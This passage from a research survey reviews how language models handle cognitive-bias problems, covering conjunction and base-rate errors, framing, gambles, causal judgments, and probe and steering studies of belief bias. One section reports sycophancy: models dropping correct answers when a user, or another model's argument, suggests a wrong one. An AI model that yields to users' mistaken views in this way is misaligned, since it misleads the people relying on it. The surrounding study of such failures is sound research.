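In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back. The other doors hide an ordinary sheep and a car. The host can't tell the two sheep apart and opens a door with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both of the remaining doors hide one. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep. Suppose this game takes place 600 times:

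- In 200 games, the contestant has picked the valuable sheep. The host has to show the ordinary one.
- In 200 games, the contestant has picked the car. The host shows the ordinary sheep in about 100 of them and the valuable one in the rest.
- In 200 games, the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep. The host has to show the valuable one.

The host shows the ordinary sheep in 300 games, and in 200 of these the valuable sheep is behind the contestant's own door. Staying therefore wins two times out of three. Several models answered "switch", which is the correct answer to the classic problem. Unlike the altered Linda problem, this one takes some calculation, so those models may have recalled the famous answer or reasoned badly. A disguised version of the altered problem, without doors or a game show, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

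Tests from autumn 2026 also have mixed results: Jhang's new base-rate scenarios gave recent models little trouble, but Jev failed the edited conjunction problem.

#### Misleading suggestions

Avena and colleagues also added a wrong answer to the counterintuitive problems, presented as the user's opinion, and compared three kinds of suggestion. Models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which is known as sycophancy.

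| Suggestion in the prompt, June 2026 | Average relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer that people often give | 11% |
| The same answer with a faulty argument written by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong answer and argument that another model had produced | 34% |

These are relative losses, so a 34% loss would take a model from 0.59 to about 0.39. Every configuration lost some accuracy, and chain of thought did not clearly reduce the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which had done well without suggestions, were among the most vulnerable to the arguments from other models.

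The researchers suggest that such arguments mislead models because they resemble correct ones in style and structure. The way the arguments were selected probably matters too. For each problem, Avena and colleagues took the wrong answer from the best-performing model that had made a mistake on it, so the argument had already misled a strong model. The faulty arguments they wrote themselves had not been tested this way, and misled models less than a bare wrong answer did.

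## Whether longer reasoning removes the errors, and on which tasks

Dual-process theories divide human thinking into fast and slow. Fast thinking is automatic and works by association, and it produces the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Slow thinking takes effort, and people can use it to check and correct that answer. In these theories, many biases come from fast thinking, and people can avoid them by stopping to deliberate.

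People often compare a model's thinking phase to slow human thinking. Kraishan argues that if the comparison is right, a model that deliberates more should be less biased. But even in people, deliberation may not always reduce bias, because it corrects a first answer only if the thinker suspects a mistake and knows how to find a better answer. Otherwise, the thinker may spend the extra time finding reasons for the first answer.

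### Three kinds of task

Whether there is a better answer to find, and a way to find it, depends on the task.

| Kind of task | Example | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Provable answer | Does this conclusion follow from these premises? | Breaking a rule of logic or probability |
| Estimation | How likely is this cause, when the problem gives no figures? | Being far from the truth, or being swayed by irrelevant information |
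| Preference | Would you rather have $500 or an even chance of $1,000? | Making choices that contradict each other |

Syllogisms, conjunction problems and base-rate problems that give all the numbers belong in the first row. Stereotype problems fall between the first two rows, because the reader has to estimate how strong the evidence is before applying Bayes' rule.

Longer reasoning should help most on problems whose answers can be proved, because a model can write out the steps and check them. The evidence is mixed even on these problems. Trained reasoning moved most of the Qwen3 models towards the modern standard of validity, and chain of thought helped nearly every model on counterintuitive probability problems. However, models that reasoned longer about a question did not give more coherent probabilities.

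### Using evidence and collecting it

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues designed a game that shows which part of a probability problem benefits from reasoning (*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, 2026). Pressing any of four buttons turns on a red or green light. Three of the buttons give red half the time, and the fourth gives red 90% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then has to name the 90% button.

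At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the player presses button A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises A's chance to

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%.

A green light would lower the probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 3 × 0.5), or 6.25%. Since all four buttons start with the same probability, the game does not test base-rate neglect.

A perfect player wins 67.8% of the time. The 46 people who completed the experiment won about 61% of their games, roughly as many as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall into two parts:

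67.8% − success rate = sampling loss + inference loss.

Suppose a model wins 50% of its games, but a perfect reasoner who saw the same lights would have won 60%. The model loses those 10 points by drawing the wrong conclusion (inference) and another 7.8 by pressing the wrong buttons (sampling).

Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort. High effort reduced the loss from poor conclusions (inference loss) by 10.9 points on average, but reduced the loss from poor button choices (sampling loss) by only 3.0. At high effort, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model still lost more than people through its choice of buttons.

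The open model gpt-oss-20b improved more on the final decision than in the sampling rounds, although at high effort it used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision. The amount of reasoning therefore doesn't explain the difference. The final decision probably improved more because it only requires adding up evidence the model already has. For sampling, the model first has to discover the best strategy, which is to keep pressing whichever available button currently looks most likely to be biased.

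### Causal judgments without numbers

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models an estimation task that psychologists had given to 48 students. In each problem, two independent causes can produce the same effect, as rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. The problems give no base rates, so no single probability is correct, but some patterns of answers make more sense than others.

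If the lawn is wet, it has probably rained, but rain becomes less likely once we learn that the sprinkler was on. This is called explaining away. People do it too little. On average, their estimates of how likely one cause was differed by only about 10 points out of 100 depending on whether the other was present. People also tend to treat the two causes as linked when they know nothing about the effect. Most of the models explained away more strongly than people and treated the causes as independent.

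These human answers may not all be errors. In real life, the same factor often affects both causes, as when a dry week makes rain less likely and sprinklers more likely. The problems did not say whether to consider such unmentioned factors, and Dettki and colleagues found that people allowed for them more than most models did.

Chain of thought mainly made the models' answers steadier. Adding irrelevant text made many models explain away less, and asking them to think step by step largely restored the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered much more consistently when asked to do this. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed in any condition, but it is reasoning-tuned and may have reasoned before answering even when not asked to. The study mainly compares two prompts, so it can't show how much reasoning is enough, although its subtitle mentions "varying compute budgets".

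Some estimates have no preferred pattern of answers. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected 25 to 30 human judgments on each of 210 everyday inferences that are likely but not certain. Eight reasoning-tuned models did not reproduce the spread of the human answers. This difference matters to anyone who wants to use models in place of people, but it is not evidence that the models reasoned badly.

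### Thirty business decisions

Kraishan's study of October 2026 is the most direct test of the prediction. Kraishan tested seven models from four families on six biases, using five short management scenarios (vignettes) for each bias. Every vignette has a control version and a version with text added or reworded to cause the bias. Kraishan set four limits on reasoning tokens and made 12,350 calls. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens each model used under each limit.

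| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The limits had different effects because Kraishan sent every request through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. Claude stayed within the limits and rarely came near the larger ones. OpenAI's models accept only an effort level, so OpenRouter converted each limit into one, and three different limits produced the same amount of thinking. The limits had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which thought even when the limit was zero. Kraishan therefore based the analysis on the number of tokens the models used rather than on the limits.

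#### The signed score

The models answered by choosing an option on a scale of 7 or 11 points. Each vignette's score is

s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1),

where k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. Suppose a high number in the text should raise estimates on an 11-point scale. If the average answer rises from 5 to 7, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. If it falls from 5 to 3, the score is −0.2. The size of the bias, ignoring the sign, is 0.2 in both cases.

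Reasoning did not reduce the bias. In all four families the bias was slightly larger with reasoning, by 0.031 on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The difference could easily be chance, but a large benefit from reasoning is unlikely on vignettes like these, because the lower end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.010, and scores without reasoning averaged around 0.25. No model became reliably less biased as it used more tokens. The best evidence for this comes from Claude, because its token use varied from zero to several hundred within the same model.

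| Bias | Average signed score | Kraishan's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | +0.16 | present |
| Framing: describing outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice | −0.34 | reversed |
| Loss aversion: losses count for more than equal gains | −0.59 | leans against the human direction |
| Confirmation bias: favouring evidence for an existing belief | −0.14 | leans against the human direction |
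| Escalation: persisting because of what one has already invested | −0.07 | leans against the human direction |
| Availability: judging by what comes easily to mind | −0.04 | absent |

With only five vignettes per bias, there is a 6.25% chance (2 × (1/2)⁵) that all five would shift in the same direction even if the manipulation had no effect, so a simple count of directions can't reach the usual 5% threshold. Kraishan used a test that also accounts for the size of the shifts, and only anchoring and framing were significant after correction for multiple tests.

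It's also doubtful that every reversed score is an error. The method assumes that the two versions of a vignette differ only in something irrelevant, so the right score is zero. But Kraishan suggests that someone maximising expected value would show the same reversal on the loss-aversion vignettes. If so, the difference between the versions of those vignettes is relevant, and the largest score in the table may reflect sensible choices.

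The vignettes test none of the three errors, so the lack of improvement on them is weak evidence about whether longer reasoning reduces those errors. A model that thinks longer about the Linda problem can recall and apply the conjunction rule, but it has no comparable rule for deciding whether to continue with a struggling project.

An extra instruction to restate every number before answering may have reduced anchoring. The bias fell on all five anchoring vignettes, but the average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

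### Choices between gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning-tuned models. They asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between two gambles, using three different pairs. The expected value of a gamble is its payoff multiplied by its probability.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
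| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. The researchers varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. They compared the choices with those that would maximize expected value.

The reasoning-tuned models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like this agent, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models. The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning-tuned ones.

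Some of the advantage disappeared when the models had to estimate the odds from lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of being given the probabilities. All the commercial models then followed expected value less closely. The change was moderate for the three reasoning-tuned commercial models, but most of the open reasoning-tuned models changed a lot.

#### What the framing measure rewards

Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning-tuned models are insensitive to whether a choice involves gains or losses. Their measure is

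frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share of runs in which the model chose option A. The score is highest when a model reverses its choice between gains and losses. The second pair of gambles shows the problem with this.

| Type of chooser | Gains | Losses | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | takes the gamble | takes the certain loss | 1 |
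| Takes certain gains but gambles to avoid losses | takes the certain gain | takes the gamble | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | takes the certain gain | takes the certain loss | 0 |

The middle row is the typical human pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found, and it gets a perfect score. Someone who always avoids risk gets zero, although that preference is consistent. This may explain why Ge and colleagues were surprised to find that framing affected people less than it affected conversational models. The correlation with expected value is better evidence about the models, but it doesn't show that they make fewer errors either, because preferring a certain $3,500 to an 80% chance of $5,000 is not a mistake.

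### Why the two studies disagree

Kraishan uses "framing" differently from Ge and colleagues. In Kraishan's vignettes, only the description of the decision is supposed to change, so a consistent model should give the same answer twice. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, winning $5,000 becomes losing $5,000, so a model that maximises expected value should change its answer. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

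The gambles also state every payoff and probability, so a model can treat a question about preferences as a calculation and choose the option with the highest expected value. Kraishan's vignettes mostly ask for a judgment on a scale. If Kraishan is right that models treat loss aversion as a matter of expected value, the two studies partly agree.

A third difference is what the researchers compared. Kraishan tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking on and off, while Ge and colleagues compared separate models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, which differ in much more than thinking. Ge and colleagues think training in mathematics is the main cause. Among their open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B followed expected value far more closely than the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Training could make a model more inclined to calculate even if further thinking doesn't help, which would fit both sets of results.

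The 7B "Think" version of the open model Olmo 3 already chose almost perfectly consistently after training on worked examples, before any reinforcement learning. Its developers then trained the conversational version from that early version, and it became less consistent. Either the later training made the model less likely to calculate, or the model stopped writing out the calculation before it answered.

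#### A third kind of framing

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases, using 220 scenario templates and over 2.8 million responses. They report that the share of biased answers, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's reasoning-tuned o4-mini to 57.3% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Knipper and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning helps with framing more than with other biases. Their data can be used to compare reasoning-tuned models with ordinary ones of the same size and family. Three of the reasoning-tuned models were trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1.

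| Biased answers, published September 2025 (ordinary → reasoning-tuned) | Framing | Representativeness | Average of eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 40% → 18% | 60% → 41% | 31% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B → DeepSeek-R1 14B | 64% → 17% | 61% → 51% | 34% → 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59% → 30% | 59% → 64% | 39% → 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek-R1 70B | 30% → 28% | 49% → 58% | 26% → 26% |

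The improvement on framing is large in three of the four pairs. The conclusion that only framing benefits is a little too strong, because QwQ-32B also improved on the other biases. However, the Llama pairs do not show a similar gain on representativeness.

An example from the study suggests why performance on framing improved. A patient must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's success rate is 89%, so the question has a provable answer, and a model that reasons long enough to convert the figures will get it right. Kraishan offers another explanation for the apparent conflict. If a model's answers shift in the opposite direction from people's, the model looks resistant when researchers count only human-like answers.

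Knipper and colleagues' representativeness results are less informative about the errors in the Linda and Steve problems than their label suggests. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are standing together, one in overalls and one in smart clothes. The answer scored as unbiased is that either could be the therapist, even though the clothes are evidence of who is who. If half of electricians and 5% of therapists would wear overalls, and the rest would dress smartly, the odds that the smartly dressed person is the therapist are 0.5 × 0.95 to 0.5 × 0.05, or 19 to 1. A model that reasons well should therefore choose the smartly dressed person and be marked wrong.

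### Beliefs and preferences across model versions

The January 2026 draft by Bini and colleagues separates beliefs from preferences more clearly. It tests twelve models from 2022 to 2024, none of them reasoning-tuned, so it shows the effects of newer and larger models but not of longer reasoning. The table counts the questions on which most of a model's answers were of the stated type.

| Model | Belief questions with rational answers (of 10) | Preference questions with human-like, irrational answers (of 6) |
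|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

On belief questions, newer models gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors, but on preference questions they did so about 23 points less often. Large models differed from small ones of the same generation in a similar way.

One preference question tests framing in the strict sense. In the first version, a person who has received $1,000 chooses between a sure gain of another $500 and an even chance of gaining another $1,000. In the second, a person who has received $2,000 chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble gives an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the sure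 option in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most people do. Llama 3 70B chose the sure option both times.

The belief questions test for two of the three errors, the conjunction fallacy and base-rate neglect. All four models answered the Linda problem, which tests for the conjunction fallacy, correctly in every run. The base-rate question is the original engineer-lawyer problem. Three of the four models always gave answers to it that Bini and colleagues classed as rational, while 90% of Claude 3 Opus's answers were neither rational nor human-like. The study's appendix puts each label below its prompt, so "base rate neglect" appears just above the Linda problem and can be mistaken for its heading.

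GPT-4 scored perfectly on the famous problem but almost entirely neglected the base rate in the new one about Jason. It may have recognised the famous wording. Bini and colleagues also put the versions with 70 and 30 engineers in the same prompt, which made it obvious that only the base rate had changed.

Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more statistical facts, while training on human feedback teaches them human preferences. They did not test either idea. Models could also produce the same contrast by recalling textbooks, which usually explain the right answer to the Linda problem but often present the gambles as evidence of what people prefer.

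Attempts to make the models more rational had little success. Telling them to act as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about 4 points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. On three of the preference questions, adding a four-step procedure for weighing the options didn't improve the answers further, and adding a summary of typical human mistakes lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points.

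These results are poor evidence against deliberation, however, because the required format made a model give its choice before it could write out any of the four steps. The models' descriptions of their own thinking have the same problem. On preference questions, answers that a model labelled "analytical" were about 40 points more likely to be rational, but the model chose the label after answering.

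## What happens inside a model that confuses plausibility with validity

A model's answers show how often a believable conclusion misleads it, but not how this happens, and the model's own explanations are unreliable. Researchers can also record the numbers an open model computes while producing an answer. They have studied belief bias this way more closely than base-rate neglect or the conjunction fallacy.

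### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of several thousand numbers. It passes this list through a series of layers, each of which changes the numbers by adding to them. The numbers at a given layer are called the model's activations.

We can treat the list as the coordinates of a point. Suppose the activations for arguments a model accepts cluster around one point, and those for arguments it rejects cluster around another. Subtracting the second point from the first gives the direction from rejection to acceptance.

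A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain certain information, such as whether a syllogism is valid. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the syllogism as valid if the total is above a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples and test the probe on new ones.

In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model is running and see whether this changes the answer.

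The usual measure of how far two directions agree is cosine similarity:

similarity = a · b / (|a| × |b|).

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a similarity of (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a similarity close to 0.

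### The validity and plausibility directions

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for both directions in ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 1,280 syllogisms about things like labradors, dogs and canines, half with true conclusions and half with false ones.

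When the models had to reply with a single word, all ten showed belief bias. The content effect ranged from 6.3 points for Qwen3-32B to 41.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Chain of thought reduced the effect to between −0.6 and 14.7 points in every model except Qwen3-32B.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found the validity direction by recording the activations at the last token before the answer, then subtracting the average for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They found the plausibility direction the same way, using single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", that the model had to call true or false. They repeated this at every layer. Using the matching direction to push the model away from its answer flipped nearly every answer in the later layers and almost none in the early ones.

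In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two models the study examines most closely, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between about 0.5 and 0.64. For comparison, the researchers extracted directions for whether a request is harmful and for which of two terms is the broader category. Neither had a similarity above 0.13 to the validity direction.

#### Whether the similarity predicts the bias

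Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 5.6 points larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity (95% confidence interval 1 to 10 points, p = 0.017). The combinations come from only ten models in three families, so this is weaker evidence than 57 independent data points would provide.

The similarity between the plausibility and validity directions does not explain why chain of thought helps. At the same similarity, the content effect was about 19 points larger without chain of thought, and the similarity did not differ significantly between prompts with and without it (p = 0.625). A model can therefore lose most of the bias even when the two directions still overlap.

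Some of the link between similarity and bias may come from the method. Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's verdicts, and a biased model more often calls an argument valid when its conclusion is plausible. Judging by the reported accuracies, 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, against 38% of those it called invalid. Subtracting the two groups' averages therefore mixes some plausibility into the validity direction, and the more biased the model, the more it mixes in. This is unlikely to be the main source of the overlap, because the overlap persisted with chain of thought, when the verdicts depended much less on plausibility.

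#### Steering one judgment with the other direction

Bertolazzi and colleagues then used the plausibility direction to steer judgments of validity. They added it when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". They also used the validity direction to steer judgments of whether statements were true.

Both kinds of steering worked in some of the later layers. In nine of the ten models, the borrowed direction flipped more than 75% of the answers in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half. Steering along the difference between "true" and "false" in a model's activations can therefore change whether the model calls an argument valid.

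#### The correction

To separate the two judgments, the researchers took the average activation over all the validity problems and subtracted the average over all the plausibility questions. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged validity without a chain of thought. The table gives their results. For the corrected models, the two middle columns can be calculated from the overall accuracy and the content effect.

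| Published October 2025 | Overall accuracy | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6% | 99.0% | 64.2% | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, corrected | 82.2% | 85.8% | 78.6% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 97.2% | 75.9% | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, corrected | 96.7% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 4.3 |

Qwen2.5-32B lost most of its bias but became hardly any better at logic. Its accuracy rose 14 points where logic and belief conflict and fell 13 where they agree. Qwen3-14B seems to have improved on both, but its corrected accuracy, 96.70%, is exactly the figure in the study's main table for the same model with chain of thought. One of the two may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer by how well the correction worked there, which inflates the results unless they used separate items to choose it.

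They suggest that models confuse plausibility with validity because most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so models are seldom trained on valid arguments for false conclusions. They did not test this explanation against training data.

### A circuit for simple syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller base model from 2019 with 345 million parameters, completes a syllogism. The model had to continue texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, and the easy mistake is B, the middle term, which appears in both premises.

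Kim and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers broke the argument by replacing the second B with another letter, then restored the original activations one component at a time to see which ones brought back the preference for C. They describe three stages:

1. Early heads repeat the first premise. B followed "all A are" the first time, so they favour B again.
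2. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, and a head in layer 11 uses this to suppress B.
3. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, and the model's preference shifts from B to C.

The model did worse when the researchers disabled these heads. When they disabled all the others, its performance on arguments with letters recovered completely. Researchers call a set of components that passes both tests a circuit.

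This circuit corrects the model's first guess, but it is hardly a rule of logic, because suppressing the repeated term could also produce an invalid conclusion. With the premises "all A are B" and "all C are B", dropping B leaves "all A are C", which doesn't follow. The task included only valid forms, so this mistake could not show up. Even so, GPT-2 Medium preferred the right term less than half the time on 8 of the 15 forms tested.

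#### Where belief comes in

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. The circuit was still necessary, but on its own it restored the model's performance only for arguments with true premises, such as "all men are humans", and not for those with false premises, such as "all people are blond". The researchers take this as a sign that other heads bring in beliefs that interfere with the reasoning. But if those heads only interfered, disabling them should have helped, so at least some of them must contribute to the right answer.

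Another test gives better evidence of interference. In "all men are humans; all humans are mortal; therefore all men are", the subject term "men" should not affect whether the model prefers "mortal" to "humans". Changing the subject term had no average effect in arguments that used letters, but in arguments that used words, on average it turned a slight preference for the right term into a slight preference for the wrong one. The size of the effect varied greatly between arguments.

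Knowledge about particular words therefore affects the result. Kim and colleagues infer that additional attention heads carry this knowledge, but this test can't identify which heads, because it changed a word and left all the heads in place.

Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Llama 3.2 1B show a similar pattern of suppression. Two small Qwen2.5 models also suppress the middle term, but at a different point in the text. In larger versions of GPT-2, the contributions of the heads are more complicated. A version of GPT-2 Medium further trained on argumentative texts has almost the same pattern as the original, so the circuit probably formed during pretraining.

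### Steering as a remedy

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce belief bias in eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Using probes, they found that information about validity and plausibility was clearest about three quarters of the way through the layers, so they steered the activations there. The steering direction was the average activation for arguments the model had judged correctly minus the average for those it had misjudged. The table shows four of the models before and after steering.

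| Published May 2025 | Accuracy | Reported content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |

Like SemEval's measure, this content effect includes any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. Valentino and colleagues found that steering in one direction generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering in the opposite direction improved it on invalid ones. Steering could therefore improve the score by correcting a preference for answering "valid" or "invalid". For Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, the best setting pushed the model towards the activations that had led to wrong answers, which is hard to explain if the direction represents good reasoning.

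A fixed push did not help Llama 3.2 3B, so the researchers made the push depend on the argument. For each new argument, a program finds the training arguments with the most similar activations and pushes the model towards the answer, valid or invalid, that is correct for most of them. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. But the program uses the correct labels of the training arguments to classify the new argument before it pushes the model. The program therefore accounts for much of the score, as the symbolic checkers did at SemEval.

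#### Replacing content with abstraction

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained small networks to predict how a model's activations would look if the words in an argument were letters. For "all flowers need water", the target is the activation for "all X need Y". They blended the prediction into the middle layers of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their score combines accuracy and bias:

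score = accuracy × (1 − content effect),

with both expressed as fractions. A model with 80% accuracy and a content effect of 30 points would score 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

| Average score, published February 2026 | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1% | 97.0% |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese | 47.8% | 85.6% |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 52.0% | 68.4% |

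In English, chain-of-thought prompting averaged 72.0% and further training averaged 95.9%. The training used only English syllogisms, so the gains in other languages can't come from memorised English wording.

Yet the method seems to do more than remove content. If that were all it did, a steered model should do no better than it does on syllogisms written with letters. In English, all six models did better than that, by 4% to 17%. Maraia and colleagues attribute this to reduced noise. A likelier reason is that the training used the correct answers. It pulled the prediction for each valid argument towards valid abstract arguments that the model had judged correctly, and away from invalid ones. The networks may therefore have learned to recognise validity and pass the answer to the model.

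#### Side effects

Steering can also damage other abilities. Valentino and colleagues found that it lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on another set of deduction problems from 62.2% to 52.2%, although it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B by a few points. Maraia and colleagues found losses on general knowledge questions, which makes sense for a method that suppresses content. They suggest using steering only for tasks that need it.

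The largest steered models are Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which Huang and colleagues tested in CogBias. They extracted directions by comparing prompts that encourage a mental shortcut with prompts that warn against it. Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. They report that Llama lost less than one percentage point on 25 general benchmarks, while Qwen lost 19.0 points when steered against biases of judgment.

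Llama's large reductions in bias required a steering strength of 1.6 to 3.0, but the researchers ran the benchmarks at 0.1, where bias fell by only 5% to 9%. In a preliminary test with ten elementary questions, such as what the capital of France is, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5. The strengths that greatly reduced bias may therefore have done so mainly by making the model less able to answer any question.

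### Whether the models normally use these directions

A random direction is a useful control for steering, because any large change to a model's activations may change its answers. Huang and colleagues tried 100 random directions of the same length as the learned ones. The difference between learned and random directions was not statistically significant in any of the eight combinations of model and type of bias. They write that the learned directions consistently did better, but in three combinations the random ones reduced bias slightly more. The reduction in bias is therefore poor evidence that the learned directions represent the biases.

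Probes can mislead too. Huang and colleagues' first probes were over 99% accurate, even in the earliest layer, where a model has done hardly any processing. The probes had learned to detect an extra instruction that appeared in only one of the two kinds of prompt. The researchers then gave both kinds a similar instruction, differing mainly in whether it endorsed the shortcut, and accuracy was still 97.8%. This is a fairer test, but the probe could still be detecting the instruction in the prompt rather than what the model goes on to do.

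Even a probe that seems to track the right property may detect only the answer a model is about to give. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument about directions for correctness, safety and social bias in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They tested four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, training probes on pairs of wrong answers to pick the one to which the model assigned the higher probability. On new questions, these probes could still pick out correct answers. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction built to favour correct answers favoured the wrong answer on questions where the model already leaned towards it. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about its own probes, which may detect a model's "output commitment" rather than a reasoning circuit.

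This could explain some of what Bertolazzi and colleagues found. They took both directions from the last token before the answer and sorted the examples by the answer that followed. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, which may be why the directions overlap and why each could flip the other's answers. Their controls don't rule this out, since naming the broader of two categories doesn't express approval, and calling a request harmless expresses it weakly at most. A better control would be to ask the model whether a sum is correct, which calls for approval but involves neither syllogisms nor facts about the world.

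Conversely, a model's activations can contain information that is missing from its answer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B descriptions of 400 medical cases, 144 of them hazardous. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The model's own answers lagged the probe's score by 53 percentage points, and steering and similar methods corrected at most a minority of the errors.

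A probe that finds validity in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information to judge arguments. Successful steering shows that changing the activations can change the answer, but the model may normally reach its answer some other way. Disabling parts of a model, as Kim and colleagues did, gives more direct evidence because it tests which parts the model needs to produce its ordinary answers. So far, they have done this in detail only for short arguments in very small models.

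#### Other errors and larger models

There seems to be no comparable study of the conjunction fallacy or base-rate neglect. Huang and colleagues' judgment dataset includes both among its 30 biases, but their steering results combine all 30. A study of the conjunction fallacy could look for a direction that represents resemblance to a stereotype and test whether steering along it changes the model's probability judgments, with random directions as a control.

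Outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading commercial models, because the developers don't release the parameters. The results may not apply to those models, since the syllogism studies cover models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly ones with a clear belief bias. Gemini 3 Flash showed no sign of the bias on plain English syllogisms. It may represent validity and plausibility separately, or the two representations may overlap as they do in the smaller models but not affect the answer, as seems to happen when the smaller models use chain of thought.

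## Reasoning deficit or pattern matching: the arguments

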